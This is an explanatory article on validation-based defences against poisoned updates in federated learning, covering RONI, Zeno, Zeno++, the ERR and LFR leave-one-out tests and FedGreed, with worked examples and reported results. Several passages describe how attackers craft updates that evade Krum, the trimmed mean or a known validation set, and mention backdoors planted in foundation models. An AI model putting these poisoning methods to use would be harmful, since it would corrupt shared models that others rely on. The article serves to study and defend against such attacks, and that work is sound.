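# Validation-based selection of model updates as a defence against poisoning, and the problem of clean validation data for large models

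## Poisoned updates and the idea of testing them on clean data

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change, called an update, to a coordinating server. This keeps the data private, but it also prevents the server from checking how a client arrived at its update, so a dishonest client can send one that damages the model. Validation-based selection is a defence against such clients. The server holds a small set of trusted examples, tests the updates on them, and keeps only those that do well. This is fairly easy to set up for a small image classifier, but for a large language model it is much harder to say what the trusted examples should be and what doing well on them means.

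### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term. Their case was the mobile phone, which holds text and photographs that would improve a language or image model but are often too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre. Training goes in rounds:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients, or to a random sample of them.
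2. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent. The client works out, on a small batch of examples, which change in the model's weights would lower the loss (a number that measures the model's error), and takes a small step in that direction.
3. Each client sends back its update. Depending on the system this is a gradient, a full set of new weights, or the difference between the new weights and the old ones.
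4. The server turns all the updates into one change to the shared model. This step is aggregation, and the usual rule is an average.

Averaging the clients' updates lets a single malicious client control the result. Suppose a model has a single weight and five clients. Four honest clients propose to change the weight by +0.07, +0.10, +0.11 and +0.12, which averages to +0.10. If the fifth client sends −100, the average of all five becomes (0.40 − 100)/5 = −19.92, which wrecks the model in one round. An attacker who can guess what the others will send can set the average to any value v by sending 5v − 0.40. For example, an update of −0.90 turns a step of +0.10 into a step of −0.10. Giving the clients different weights in the average does not help, because Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear combination of the updates tolerates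 even one such client.

### What a bad client can do

Such a client is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing. A Byzantine client may send anything, through malice or malfunction, and may collude with others. A poisoned update is one built or trained to do harm. A client can make one in two ways. It can corrupt its own training data and then train as normal; *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of relabelling every apple as a banana. Or it can skip the training and write the update's numbers directly, which gives the attacker much more freedom.

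Attackers also have different aims. Untargeted poisoning tries to make the model worse in general or prevent it from converging. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only on inputs with a particular trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so the backdoor is hard to detect from its ordinary error rate.

Honest clients also differ from one another, which makes the problem harder. Hospitals may treat patients of different ages, and phone owners may write in different languages or use slang. Such differences in data or task are called heterogeneity, or non-IID data ("not independent and identically distributed"). McMahan and colleagues treated them as a defining feature of the setting. These differences push honest updates in different directions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the divergence accumulates over the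 rounds, so the model converges more slowly and performs worse in the end.

All of this applies even more to foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2024) write in *Advances and Open Challenges in Federated Foundation Models* that the models in traditional federated learning usually have under 10 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, and its weights take up around 350 GB. Few clients can train or send that much, so clients commonly train a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, the client trains and sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

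Ren and colleagues expect untargeted poisoning to be harder against foundation models, because the stronger attacks require the attacker to train a stand-in copy of the model repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation. But they expect backdoors to be harder to find, because foundation models perform a much wider range of tasks.

### Comparing updates with one another

The best-known defences replace the average with a rule that compares the updates and discounts outliers. In Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and adopts the update with the smallest sum. (With m clients, of whom at most c are Byzantine, it counts the m − c − 2 nearest.) *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each weight separately: the median, and the trimmed mean,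 in which the server drops the few largest and few smallest values and averages the rest. All three rules repair the damage in the example above, where one of the five updates is −100. Krum gives +0.11, the median +0.10 and the trimmed mean about +0.09.

They do so only while honest clients are in the majority. Suppose that three of the five clients collude and each send −0.50. The three updates are identical, so Krum picks one of them, and the median is also −0.50. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) quantifies this dependence. It proves that, for a slightly altered Krum with f Byzantine clients among n, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the mean squared spread of the honest updates, where κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). With 100 clients, κ is 8 when 20 are Byzantine and 153 when 49 are. When 50 are, there is no bound. The honest spread matters just as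 much here, because the bound is a multiple of it and so weakens as clients become more heterogeneous. Ren and colleagues raise the same problem for foundation models, where honest updates for different tasks may lie so far apart that distances between them mean little.

Even with an honest majority and similar clients, these rules do worse in practice than the theory suggests. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) computed poisoned updates to get past them by pushing the aggregate as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have moved. When they trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits with Krum as the rule, the attack raised its error rate from 0.11 to 0.75. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which bound the error only up to a constant factor, and Fang and colleagues point out that the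 constant can be large. Research on this family of rules continues, for example in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), which is about MultiKrum, a variant of Krum.

### A standard from outside the clients

A clean validation set, meaning trusted examples free of poison, lets the server judge updates using data that does not come from the clients. In the example with three colluders, the server applies −0.50 to one copy of the model and +0.10 to another, then measures the loss of each on its trusted examples. The loss goes up with −0.50 and down with +0.10. Neither result depends on how many clients sent −0.50, so in principle the server can pick out a good update even when most are bad. However, the test depends on the validation data. If the examples are themselves poisoned, or do not resemble what the clients are training for, the server will reject the wrong updates with no sign of the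 mistake.

Every defence of this type has the same parts, though the choices differ:

- A clean validation set. It has to come from somewhere other than the clients' unchecked data, and it is usually small.
- A measure of how well a model does on that set, normally loss or accuracy. Loss responds to any shift in the model's confidence. Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, so on 100 examples it moves in steps of one percentage point and may not register a single update at all.
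- A score for each update. The server can apply the update alone to the current model and see what happens, or it can compute the aggregate twice, with the update and without it, and take the difference.
- A cutoff, which may be a fixed number of updates to keep or drop, or a threshold on the score. With a fixed number the server needs some idea of how many clients are Byzantine.
- An aggregation rule for the updates that remain. An average will do if the test has caught everything harmful. A server that doubts this can use the median or Krum at this point as well.

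### Reject on Negative Impact

The idea is older than federated learning and comes from spam filtering. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled email. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on these messages, it counts ordinary words as evidence of spam and starts to remove legitimate mail from the inbox. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter not worth using.

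Nelson and colleagues' defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the spam filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 emails for training and 50 for validation from the existing pool, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the candidate, and compares their mistakes on the 50. After five such draws, the defender averages the differences and rejects the candidate if it did significant harm. The researchers tested this on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each, and on 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these figures rejected every attack message and no ordinary spam, though the experiment was small and preliminary.

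RONI failed against a second attack, in which the attacker knows roughly what one future email will contain, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam with the words of that bid. RONI could not separate these messages from ordinary spam, because they affect how the filter classifies an email that has not yet arrived and may not change its results on the validation messages. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Marginean and colleagues (2018) describe a targeted version of RONI that measures only the effect on the classification under attack, which presumably helps only a defender who can guess the target. They also note that both versions may miss poisoned examples that do little harm individually and cause the error only when the model trains on many of them together.

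RONI tests training examples, which a federated server never sees. Fang and colleagues applied the idea to updates, with rules that reject an update for its effect on validation error or loss. Unlike RONI, these rules don't require the server to train anything for the test, because the client has already done the training. The server only has to apply the update and run the model on the validation set. But one update may carry what a client learned from thousands of examples, so mistakenly rejecting it can discard far more information than rejecting a single email.

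### The 2024 survey and its three objections

The name "top performance selection" comes from the survey by Ren and colleagues, who sort the aggregation rules against poisoning into three classes. Geometrical outlier detection includes Krum, the trimmed mean and similar rules. Top performance selection covers rules that keep the updates that perform best on a clean validation set. The survey's examples are Zeno and Zeno++, which score updates by how much they reduce validation loss, and the work of Fang and colleagues. Hybrid schemes, the third class, typically train a reference model on clean data at the server, then discard updates that differ greatly from it or give them less weight.

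Ren and colleagues doubt that top-performance selection is feasible for foundation models, and give three reasons:

- Clients work on very different tasks, so an honest update may score poorly on the server's validation set.
- It is unclear which metrics capture the performance of a foundation model, so it is also unclear what the validation set should contain.
- The models and their datasets are so large that evaluating every update is costly.

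These arguments are not backed by measurements. The survey gives no figure for how often an honest update would fail the test or how many resources the testing would take. The federated foundation-model systems it lists all aggregated updates by plain averaging or a close equivalent, without testing them.

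## Scoring an update by the loss it removes: Zeno and Zeno++

In Zeno, the server applies each update to a copy of the model and measures how much the validation loss falls. Zeno++ estimates this drop with less computation, which lets the server judge an update as soon as it arrives, without waiting for the other clients.

### The descent score

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, give each update u the score

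f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where

- x is the current model, written as one long list of weights.
- u is the client's update. Here it is a gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises, so the server subtracts it from the model.
- γ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The model would become x − γu if the server applied u alone.
- f_r is the average loss on n_r examples that the server draws at random from its clean validation set.
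- ‖u‖² is the squared length of u, the sum of the squares of its entries.
- ρ is a small positive number that sets the weight of the penalty.

The first two terms together give the fall in validation loss that u would produce by itself. The third term lowers the score of long updates. Xie and colleagues reason that a short update does limited harm even if malicious, and that honest updates cancel it more easily.

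One round of Zeno goes as follows:

1. The server sends x to all m clients and waits for their m updates. Of these, q come from Byzantine clients.
2. When all the updates have arrived, the server draws n_r validation examples.
3. It computes the score of every update on these same examples.
4. It sorts the updates by score and drops the b lowest.
5. It averages the remaining m − b updates and subtracts γ times the average from x.

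The server ranks updates by preference and never labels a client as malicious. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) explain in the published version of the paper that they chose this approach because suspecting every client is likely to produce false positives.

### Five updates, scored

Suppose a model has two weights, written as a vector x, and its loss is half the squared length of x, so the best model is (0, 0). At the current model, x = (1, 1), the loss is 1 and the true gradient is also (1, 1). Let γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005. Three honest clients send the true gradient or something close to it. Two Byzantine clients send updates that point the opposite way, and one of those updates is very short.

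| Update | Client | Loss after this update alone | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | honest | 0.8100 | 0.00100 | 0.1890 |
| (1.2, 0.8) | honest | 0.8104 | 0.00104 | 0.1886 |
| (0.8, 1.2) | honest | 0.8104 | 0.00104 | 0.1886 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | Byzantine | 1.0201 | 0.00001 | −0.0201 |
| (−1, −1) | Byzantine | 1.2100 | 0.00100 | −0.2110 |

With b = 2, the server drops both harmful updates. The other three average to (1, 1), and the loss falls to 0.810. With b = 1, the short harmful update stays in, so the average shrinks to (0.725, 0.725) and the loss falls only to 0.860. Averaging all five updates gives (0.38, 0.38) and a loss of 0.925. This reduces the loss by about two-fifths as much as averaging only the honest updates.

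In the b = 1 case, the server keeps an update with a negative score. Zeno always keeps m − b updates, however low their scores, so its protection depends on b being large enough.

### Why the server draws its examples last

In this example the validation loss equals the true loss, but a real server has to estimate the true loss from a few samples. Xie and colleagues used only four per round in their image experiments. An attacker who knew which four could craft an update that lowers the loss on those images but damages the model on everything else.

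To see how, suppose the data contains two equally common kinds of example. The loss is the square of the first weight on one kind and the square of the second weight on the other, so the average loss is the same as before. The server validates on a single example of the first kind, and an attacker who knows this sends (1, −3). The first weight falls from 1 to 0.9 and the second rises from 1 to 1.3, so the true loss rises from 1 to 1.25. But the loss on the server's example depends only on the first weight, and the update scores 0.185. The honest update (0.8, 1.2) scores 0.153 on the same example. If these two compete with the other two honest updates and b = 1, the server drops that honest update and keeps the attack.

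The server draws the examples after the updates have arrived, so the attacker must choose an update without knowing which examples the server will use. If the example turns out to be of the second kind, the same attack scores −0.695 and comes last. The server also draws new examples every round, so knowing the last round's examples doesn't help the attacker.

Even an attacker who is only guessing still gets (1, −3) through half the time in this example. Drawing the validation examples late makes each update independent of them, but the server's choice among the updates still depends on them, because it picks whichever updates happened to do well on those examples. The proof in the published paper leaves this effect out, because it averages over the validation examples as if the chosen updates did not depend on them. The effect shrinks as the server draws more examples per round.

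### Why one honest client can be enough

Zeno's guarantee relies on the fact that, for every i up to m − q, the i-th best of all m updates scores at least as well as the i-th best of the m − q honest ones. If it scored worse, i honest updates would rank above it, but there are only i − 1 places above it. So a Byzantine update can take an honest update's place only by scoring at least as well on the validation examples.

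This argument does not rely on an honest majority. Suppose four of five clients send (−1, −1) and the fifth sends (1, 1). The median is (−1, −1), which raises the loss to 1.21. Zeno with b = 4 keeps only the best update, the honest one, and the loss falls to 0.810. The argument does require b ≥ q, so that the server keeps no more updates than there are honest clients. Every kept update then has an honest counterpart that it matches or beats. With b = 1 and two Byzantine clients, the fourth kept update had no such counterpart.

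Updates that each lower the loss can have an average that doesn't. For example, suppose a model has one weight, x, and its loss is −½x², so that x = 0 is the top of a ridge. From there, the updates +1 and −1 each lower the loss by γ²/2, but their average is zero and leaves the model where it is. With ρ = γ²/2, the penalty cancels these individual gains, and both updates score zero. More generally, let |μ| measure how sharply the loss can bend downwards. If ρ is at least |μ|γ²/2, Zeno's step lowers the validation loss by at least the average score of the m − b best honest updates. If the loss is convex, it never bends downwards and no penalty is needed.

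### The bound and its floor

To turn this into a statement about the whole of training, Xie and colleagues assume the following:

- The validation loss is unbiased. Averaged over random draws of examples, f_r equals F, the true loss that training is supposed to lower.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant L times the distance the model moves. Its downward bending is limited too, as above.
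- The honest gradients have bounded variance. The expected squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the true gradient is at most V.
- The server drops at least as many updates as there are Byzantine clients, and fewer than all of them (q ≤ b < m).

In practice, the first assumption requires the server to have trusted data that resembles the training data. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) lists this requirement as Zeno's weakness and calls it impractical in some circumstances.

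The main result covers clients whose data all come from the same distribution; clients with different data need a separate one. Suppose training runs for T rounds with a learning rate proportional to 1/√T. Then the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over the rounds, is at most the sum of two terms. One is of order 1/√T. The other is of order

(b − q + 1)(m − q)V / (m − b)²

A gradient of length zero means the model has reached a stationary point, where small changes no longer lower the loss. Increasing the number of rounds, T, shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second, so the theorem guarantees only that training gets close to a stationary point. The 2022 survey describes Zeno as converging as quickly as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which is true only of the first term.

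The size of this floor depends on how many updates are honest and how many the server discards. With 20 clients, none Byzantine, and b = 0, the expression equals V/20, the usual variance of an average of 20 gradients. With 12 Byzantine clients and b = 12, it is V/8. With 19 Byzantine clients and b = 19, it is V, so the guarantee for a single honest client is about as good as the noise in that client's gradient allows. Discarding more updates than there are Byzantine clients raises the floor. With 8 Byzantine clients, the expression is about 0.94V when b = 12, compared with 0.08V when b = 8.

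In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, this noise fades as the steps get smaller, because the errors of honest gradients cancel over many rounds. Zeno selects updates by their effect on the loss, so the ones it keeps are not a random sample, and the bound does not rely on their errors cancelling. Clients can still lower both V and the floor by computing each gradient on more examples.

### Tests with 8 or 12 faulty clients out of 20

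The main experiments used a small convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. In each round, 20 clients each computed a gradient on 100 images, so one pass through the data took 25 rounds. Either 8 or 12 of the clients were faulty. The faulty clients either trained on images with wrong labels (label flipping) or sent the negative of a gradient (sign flipping, which the published paper calls bit-flipping).

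Zeno outperformed plain averaging, the median and Krum. The gap was clearest with 12 faulty clients, when the median and Krum no longer have any guarantee. Xie and colleagues give the results as curves, without final accuracies in the text, so the advantage is hard to quantify. The experiments also favour Zeno, because a reversed gradient or one learned from wrong labels will usually raise the loss on clean images. They do not show how Zeno performs against an attacker who designs updates to score well.

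The 2018 draft includes further experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that help to explain when each of the other rules fails. They again used 20 clients and averaged results over ten runs. In one attack, each Byzantine client multiplied its own gradient by a negative number. When that number was large, Krum did well even against a Byzantine majority, because Krum selects from a tight cluster and the enlarged gradients lay far apart. In a second attack, the Byzantine clients all sent the same negative multiple of the average honest gradient. Krum then failed with only 8 of 20 clients Byzantine, a number its theory allows, because the identical updates formed the tightest cluster. Plain averaging did better than the defences when the attackers were few and their updates were no larger than honest ones.

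When most clients were Byzantine, Zeno was the only rule tested in the draft that converged in every experiment. Xie and colleagues suggest the median as an alternative that needs less computation when most clients are honest. On CIFAR-10, Zeno did best in all settings but one, and they say that tuning n_r and ρ would improve its result in that setting.

Theory and practice conflict on how large the penalty ρ should be. In theory, a loss that bends downwards needs a larger penalty. The draft's theorem requires even more than the ridge argument does, with ρ at about γ/2 when |μ| is small. But a large penalty outweighs the fall in loss that the score is meant to measure, and Zeno failed in experiments when ρ was too high and many clients were Byzantine. The researchers got good results with ρ = γ/40 and γ/100, well below what the draft's proof covers, and found that reducing ρ made little difference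 once it was under about γ/20.

The effect of increasing b, the number of dropped updates, also differed from the theory. Accuracy improved with larger b, although the bound gets worse as b rises above q. Xie and colleagues attribute this to removing more potentially harmful updates. The number of validation examples mattered little, which helps a server that can use only a few.

### Judging updates one at a time

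Zeno's server has to wait for all the clients before it can rank their updates, so each round takes as long as the slowest client. In asynchronous training, the server changes the model each time an update arrives. This is faster when some clients are much slower than others, but it leaves the server without a batch of updates to compare, which most defences rely on. A Byzantine client can also send many updates in a row while honest clients are still computing. Honest updates become harder to recognise too, since a slow client may have computed its gradient on a model that the server has since changed several times.

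*Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) introduced Kardam, an earlier defence for this setting. Kardam records how fast each client's gradients change as the model changes, and filters out the outliers. It requires that fewer than a third of the clients are Byzantine, that the server can identify the sender of each update, and that honest updates make up a majority of any 2q + 1 successive arrivals. An attacker who can send false identities or flood the server breaks these conditions.

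Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, drop all three requirements by comparing each update with the server's own data. They present the method in two stages. The first, Zeno+, does this for each arriving update:

1. The server rescales the update so that it has the same length as the validation gradient, the gradient of the loss f_s on a random batch of validation examples. (f_s plays the same part as f_r in Zeno.) Call the rescaled update g.
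2. It computes the descent score of g.
3. If the score is at least −γε, where ε is a small number chosen in advance, the server applies g. Otherwise it discards g and waits for the next update.

The fixed threshold replaces the ranking. Xie and colleagues did not run Zeno+ in their experiments because calculating the full score for every arriving update takes too much computation.

Zeno++, the second stage, replaces the trial with an estimate. For a short step, the loss changes almost in proportion to the step, so the fall in loss from applying g is close to γ⟨∇f_s(x), g⟩. Here ∇f_s(x) is the validation gradient, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The score becomes

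γ⟨∇f_s(x), g⟩ − ρ‖g‖²

The server computes the validation gradient once, stores it, and uses it for many updates, so it no longer needs to run the model for each one. The server refreshes the gradient when idle or after every k changes to the model, so the gradient may belong to a slightly older model. Xie and colleagues suggest setting k to the number of clients.

### A test of direction

In the earlier example, the validation gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1). Zeno++ gives the honest update (1, 1) a score of 0.199, a little above its Zeno score of 0.189, because the estimate ignores the curvature of the loss. The short harmful update (−0.1, −0.1) scored only −0.020 in Zeno. Zeno++ first stretches it to (−1, −1), which lowers its score to −0.201, the same as that of the other harmful update. A very long update gains nothing from its length, because the server shortens it.

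Since every g has the same length as the stored gradient v, only its direction can affect the outcome. Dividing the test through by γ‖v‖² turns it into a condition on θ, the angle between the update and v:

cos θ ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

In their experiments, Xie and colleagues used γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1, which makes the right-hand side 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². When ‖v‖² is 1, the test accepts any update within about 95 degrees of the validation gradient. When ‖v‖² falls below about 0.098, the right-hand side is less than −1 and every update passes, even one that points exactly opposite the validation gradient. Each such update does little damage, because the server has also shrunk it to the length of v. By the linear estimate, ε limits the rise in validation loss from any accepted update to at most γε, which is 0.01 here.

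### What the theory of Zeno++ covers

The theorem for Zeno++ puts no limit on the number of Byzantine clients or on the delay of their updates. Its assumptions are about the loss and the server:

- The true loss and the validation loss are smooth.
- The squared lengths of the true gradient and the validation gradient never exceed V₁, and that of the validation gradient never falls below some V₂ greater than zero.
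- The expected squared distance between the validation gradient and the true gradient is at most V₃. This is the formal version of saying that the validation data resemble the training data.
- The stored validation gradient is at most k steps old.

For any α > 0 with ρ ≥ α√γV₁/V₂, the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T accepted updates, is then at most

(F(x₀) − F_min)/(α√γT) + (√γ/α) · O(k²V₁ + V₃ + ε)

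where F(x₀) is the loss at the start, F_min is the lowest possible loss, and O(·) hides a constant factor.

The 2019 draft concludes that, with a learning rate proportional to 1/T, the bound shrinks like 1/√T and the model converges to a stationary point. This requires a fixed α, but with α fixed, the theorem also requires ρ/γ to grow like 1/√γ. The best possible update points exactly along v, so its cosine is 1, and it passes only if ρ/γ ≤ 1 + ε/‖v‖². For a small enough learning rate, even this update fails the test and training stops. The server can avoid this by shrinking α in proportion to √γ, but the second term of the bound then settles at a constant. Zeno++ therefore also has an error floor, which includes the mismatch V₃ between validation and training data.

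The later versions make more cautious claims. In the conference version, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2020) call the result an error bound, whereas in the draft they described it as convergence. A revised text of *Zeno++* adds that T counts only accepted updates, and that there is no theoretical analysis of how many will be accepted. How long a server must wait for T accepted updates therefore has to be found by experiment.

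### Zeno++ in practice

For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Xie and colleagues set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images as the validation set and divided the rest at random among ten clients. The clients and the server both used batches of 128 images. The server refreshed its validation gradient every ten steps, so it computed an average of 12.8 example gradients per step, far fewer than a client. To imitate slow clients, they delayed updates by a random number of steps, up to a maximum between 5 and 15. They ran each experiment ten times for 200 passes through the data.

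The attackers multiplied their gradients by −10. With four of the ten clients Byzantine, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than undefended training with no attack, and much faster than Kardam. With eight Byzantine clients, it slowed further but made reasonable progress, while undefended training and Kardam failed. The researchers also tested label flipping with four and six Byzantine clients, replacing each label y from 0 to 9 with 9 − y. Across all attacks, Zeno++ converged faster than the other methods. Later versions of the paper add a language-modelling benchmark, WikiText-2.

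In doing this, Zeno++ also rejected about half of the honest gradients. If eight of ten clients were Byzantine and all clients sent updates equally often, only about one update in ten would be both honest and accepted. Kardam filtered out all the Byzantine gradients, as Damaskinos and colleagues had reported, but also nearly 99% of the honest ones.

The settings mattered to different degrees. Changing ε made little difference, while a larger ρ or a less frequently refreshed validation gradient slowed learning.

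Zeno++ accepts only updates that roughly agree with the validation gradient, so Xie and colleagues checked whether it amounts to training on the validation set. They trained a model on the server's 2,500 images alone, with the best learning rate they could find. That model did badly on both training and test images, and Zeno++ did much better even under attack. The 2,500 images were too few to train a good model, but the server could still use them to choose among the clients' gradients.

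## Leave-one-out tests and the choice of how many updates to keep

Zeno scores each update as if the server would apply it alone, but the server applies an aggregate of many updates. Fang and colleagues therefore test the aggregate with and without each update, much as RONI does with single training examples.

### ERR and LFR

The server needs a small validation set, an aggregation rule such as the trimmed mean, and an upper bound c on the number of Byzantine clients. In each round:

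1. It aggregates all the updates into a model A.
2. For each update in turn, it aggregates all the others into a model B.
3. It measures A and B on the validation set and subtracts B's result from A's. The difference is the update's leave-one-out impact. A positive impact means that the model does worse with the update than without it.
4. It removes the c updates with the largest impact.
5. It aggregates the rest with the same rule, which gives the new shared model.

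Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) measures the share of validation examples that the model gets wrong. Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) measures the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer. A third version, the union, removes every update that either test would remove, so it drops between c and 2c updates. The 2024 survey by Ren and colleagues lists this work under accuracy, although the work proposes both tests and the loss test did better.

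### What the tests caught

Fang and colleagues tested the defences on MNIST with logistic regression, a simple classifier with one layer of weights. The attacker controlled 20 of the 100 clients. The clients formed ten groups, one per digit, and each image had a 50% chance of going to the group for its digit, which made the data moderately heterogeneous. The server validated on 100 images drawn at random from the test set, and it was given the number of clients the attacker controlled (c = 20). Both conditions favour the defence, since few real servers would have that number or a sample of the test data.

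The attacker knew only the data and updates of its own 20 clients, and used one of two attacks. In the attack on the trimmed mean, it estimated which way each weight would move, then sent values three to four standard deviations from its clients' average in the opposite direction. In the attack on Krum, it built one update that moved every weight against the estimated direction, as far as it could while still expecting Krum to select it. The other 19 clients sent near-copies to make that update look well supported.

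Without an attack, the error rate was 0.14 with Krum, 0.12 with the trimmed mean and 0.13 with the median, and none of the tests changed these figures. Under attack, the error rates were as follows.

| Aggregation rule | Attack built for | No test | ERR | LFR | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
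| Trimmed mean | trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

LFR completely undid the attack built for the trimmed mean, for both the trimmed mean and the median. Under the attack built for Krum, Krum with LFR still had an error rate of 0.58, about four times the normal level. For the trimmed mean and the median, all three tests made the Krum attack more damaging. ERR also raised the median's error rate from 0.19 to 0.25 under the trimmed-mean attack. Fang and colleagues attribute such increases to the removal of honest updates.

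### Why loss worked better than the error rate

Fang and colleagues do not explain the gap between ERR and LFR, but much of it probably arises because the error rate on 100 examples can change only in steps of one percentage point. Many updates will change no prediction, so they tie at an impact of zero and the server has to choose among them arbitrarily. If it removed 20 of the 100 updates at random, it would remove four attackers and 16 honest clients on average, so attackers would still make up a fifth of the rest. The trimmed mean's small improvement with ERR, from 0.23 to 0.21, is not far from what random removal would give. Ties do not explain why ERR made the median worse.

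The error rate can also fail to reveal updates that do a lot of damage. Suppose the model is tested on one validation image, and its margin is positive when it classifies the image correctly and negative when it doesn't. Three honest updates each produce a margin of +1, two harmful ones each produce −4, and averaging the updates averages the margins. With all five, the margin is −1. Without one of the harmful updates it is −0.25, and without one of the honest ones it is −1.5. The model is wrong in every case, so all five updates have an error impact of zero.

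The loss does distinguish harmful updates from honest ones. The usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is 1.31 with all five updates, 0.83 without one of the harmful ones, and 1.70 without one of the honest ones. Each harmful update has an impact of about +0.49 and each honest one about −0.39, so LFR with c = 2 removes the two harmful updates.

### Scoring an update alone or by its marginal effect

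A leave-one-out impact depends on the other updates in the round, so colluding attackers can influence one another's scores. Suppose, as in the Zeno example, that a model has two weights and its loss is half the squared length of the weight vector. The model is now at (1, 0), where the loss is 0.5. The server averages the updates and subtracts a tenth of the average from the weights. Three honest clients send (1, 0), the true gradient. Two attackers send (−1, 16) and (−1, −16). Both push the first weight the wrong way, and their large second entries cancel in the average.

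| Updates in the average | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| all five | 0.480 |
| all except one attacker's | 0.531 |
| all except one honest client's | 0.500 |
| the three honest ones | 0.405 |
| one honest and both attackers' | 0.534 |

Removing one attacker's update leaves nothing to offset the second entry of the other's, so the loss rises. Each attacker's update therefore has an impact of −0.051, which looks better than the −0.020 of each honest client's. With c = 2, LFR removes two honest updates and the loss rises to 0.534. Removing both attackers' updates would have reduced it to 0.405, but a test that removes one update at a time doesn't measure the effect of removing both. Scoring each update alone identifies both attackers, because either of their updates by itself raises the loss to 1.885.

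The attack on Krum probably benefits from a simpler kind of masking. Krum selects a single update, so removing any other usually changes nothing, and removing the selected one changes little if a near-copy takes its place. Nearly every update, honest or poisoned, then has an impact close to zero on both loss and error. This would explain why LFR did so poorly here and why the union did better, since the union removes more updates and may thin out the group of copies.

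The median also hides differences between updates. With 100 values for a weight, removing any one of the upper 50 shifts the median to the same place, however extreme that value was. An attacker's update therefore stands out only if it lies on the harmful side for many more weights than an honest update does. The attack built for the trimmed mean meets this condition because it pushes against the expected direction on every weight, and LFR caught it.

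Scoring each update on its own has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how updates combine. In the earlier example of a model at the top of a ridge, the updates +1 and −1 cancel. A leave-one-out test detects this, because removing either update lets the model move and the loss fall. Neither kind of score is best in every case, and both take similar amounts of computation. For m clients, the server evaluates m models to score updates individually and m + 1 to compute leave-one-out impacts.

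### Fixed numbers, thresholds and clusters

Whichever score the server uses, it also has to decide how many updates to drop. ERR, LFR and Zeno all drop a fixed number, which is simple but removes honest updates in every round without an attack. Fang and colleagues warn that their defences make the model slower to learn from new data, since updates that reflect it may look malicious.

A threshold, as in RONI and Zeno++, lets the number of updates kept vary from round toround. The server can keep every update when all clients are honest and drop most of them during a large attack. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and a suitable value may change during training. Late in training, even good updates lower the loss only slightly, so a cutoff that worked at the start can be too strict.

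The server can also look for a gap in the scores. In *FedGreed*, Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier method of theirs that uses k-means clustering to divide the clients into two groups by validation loss, then keeps the group with the lower loss. The method's theoretical guarantee requires a known lower bound on the number of honest clients. Because the method always forms two groups, it discards some honest updates even when no client is malicious.

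### Growing the kept set: FedGreed

FedGreed, the newer method, needs no threshold or preset number of updates to keep. Each client sends its locally trained model to the server, which measures each model's loss on its own trusted data and ranks the models from lowest to highest loss. The server starts with the lowest-loss model and averages in the others in order, stopping when an addition fails to lower the loss of the average. The resulting average becomes the new shared model.

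The resulting model always does at least as well on the trusted data as the best individual model, and therefore as any honest client's model, even if only one client is honest. The server can guarantee at least one honest model by training its own on trusted data. Kritharakis and colleagues say that the method has bounded error under standard assumptions, but they leave out the theorem and its proof.

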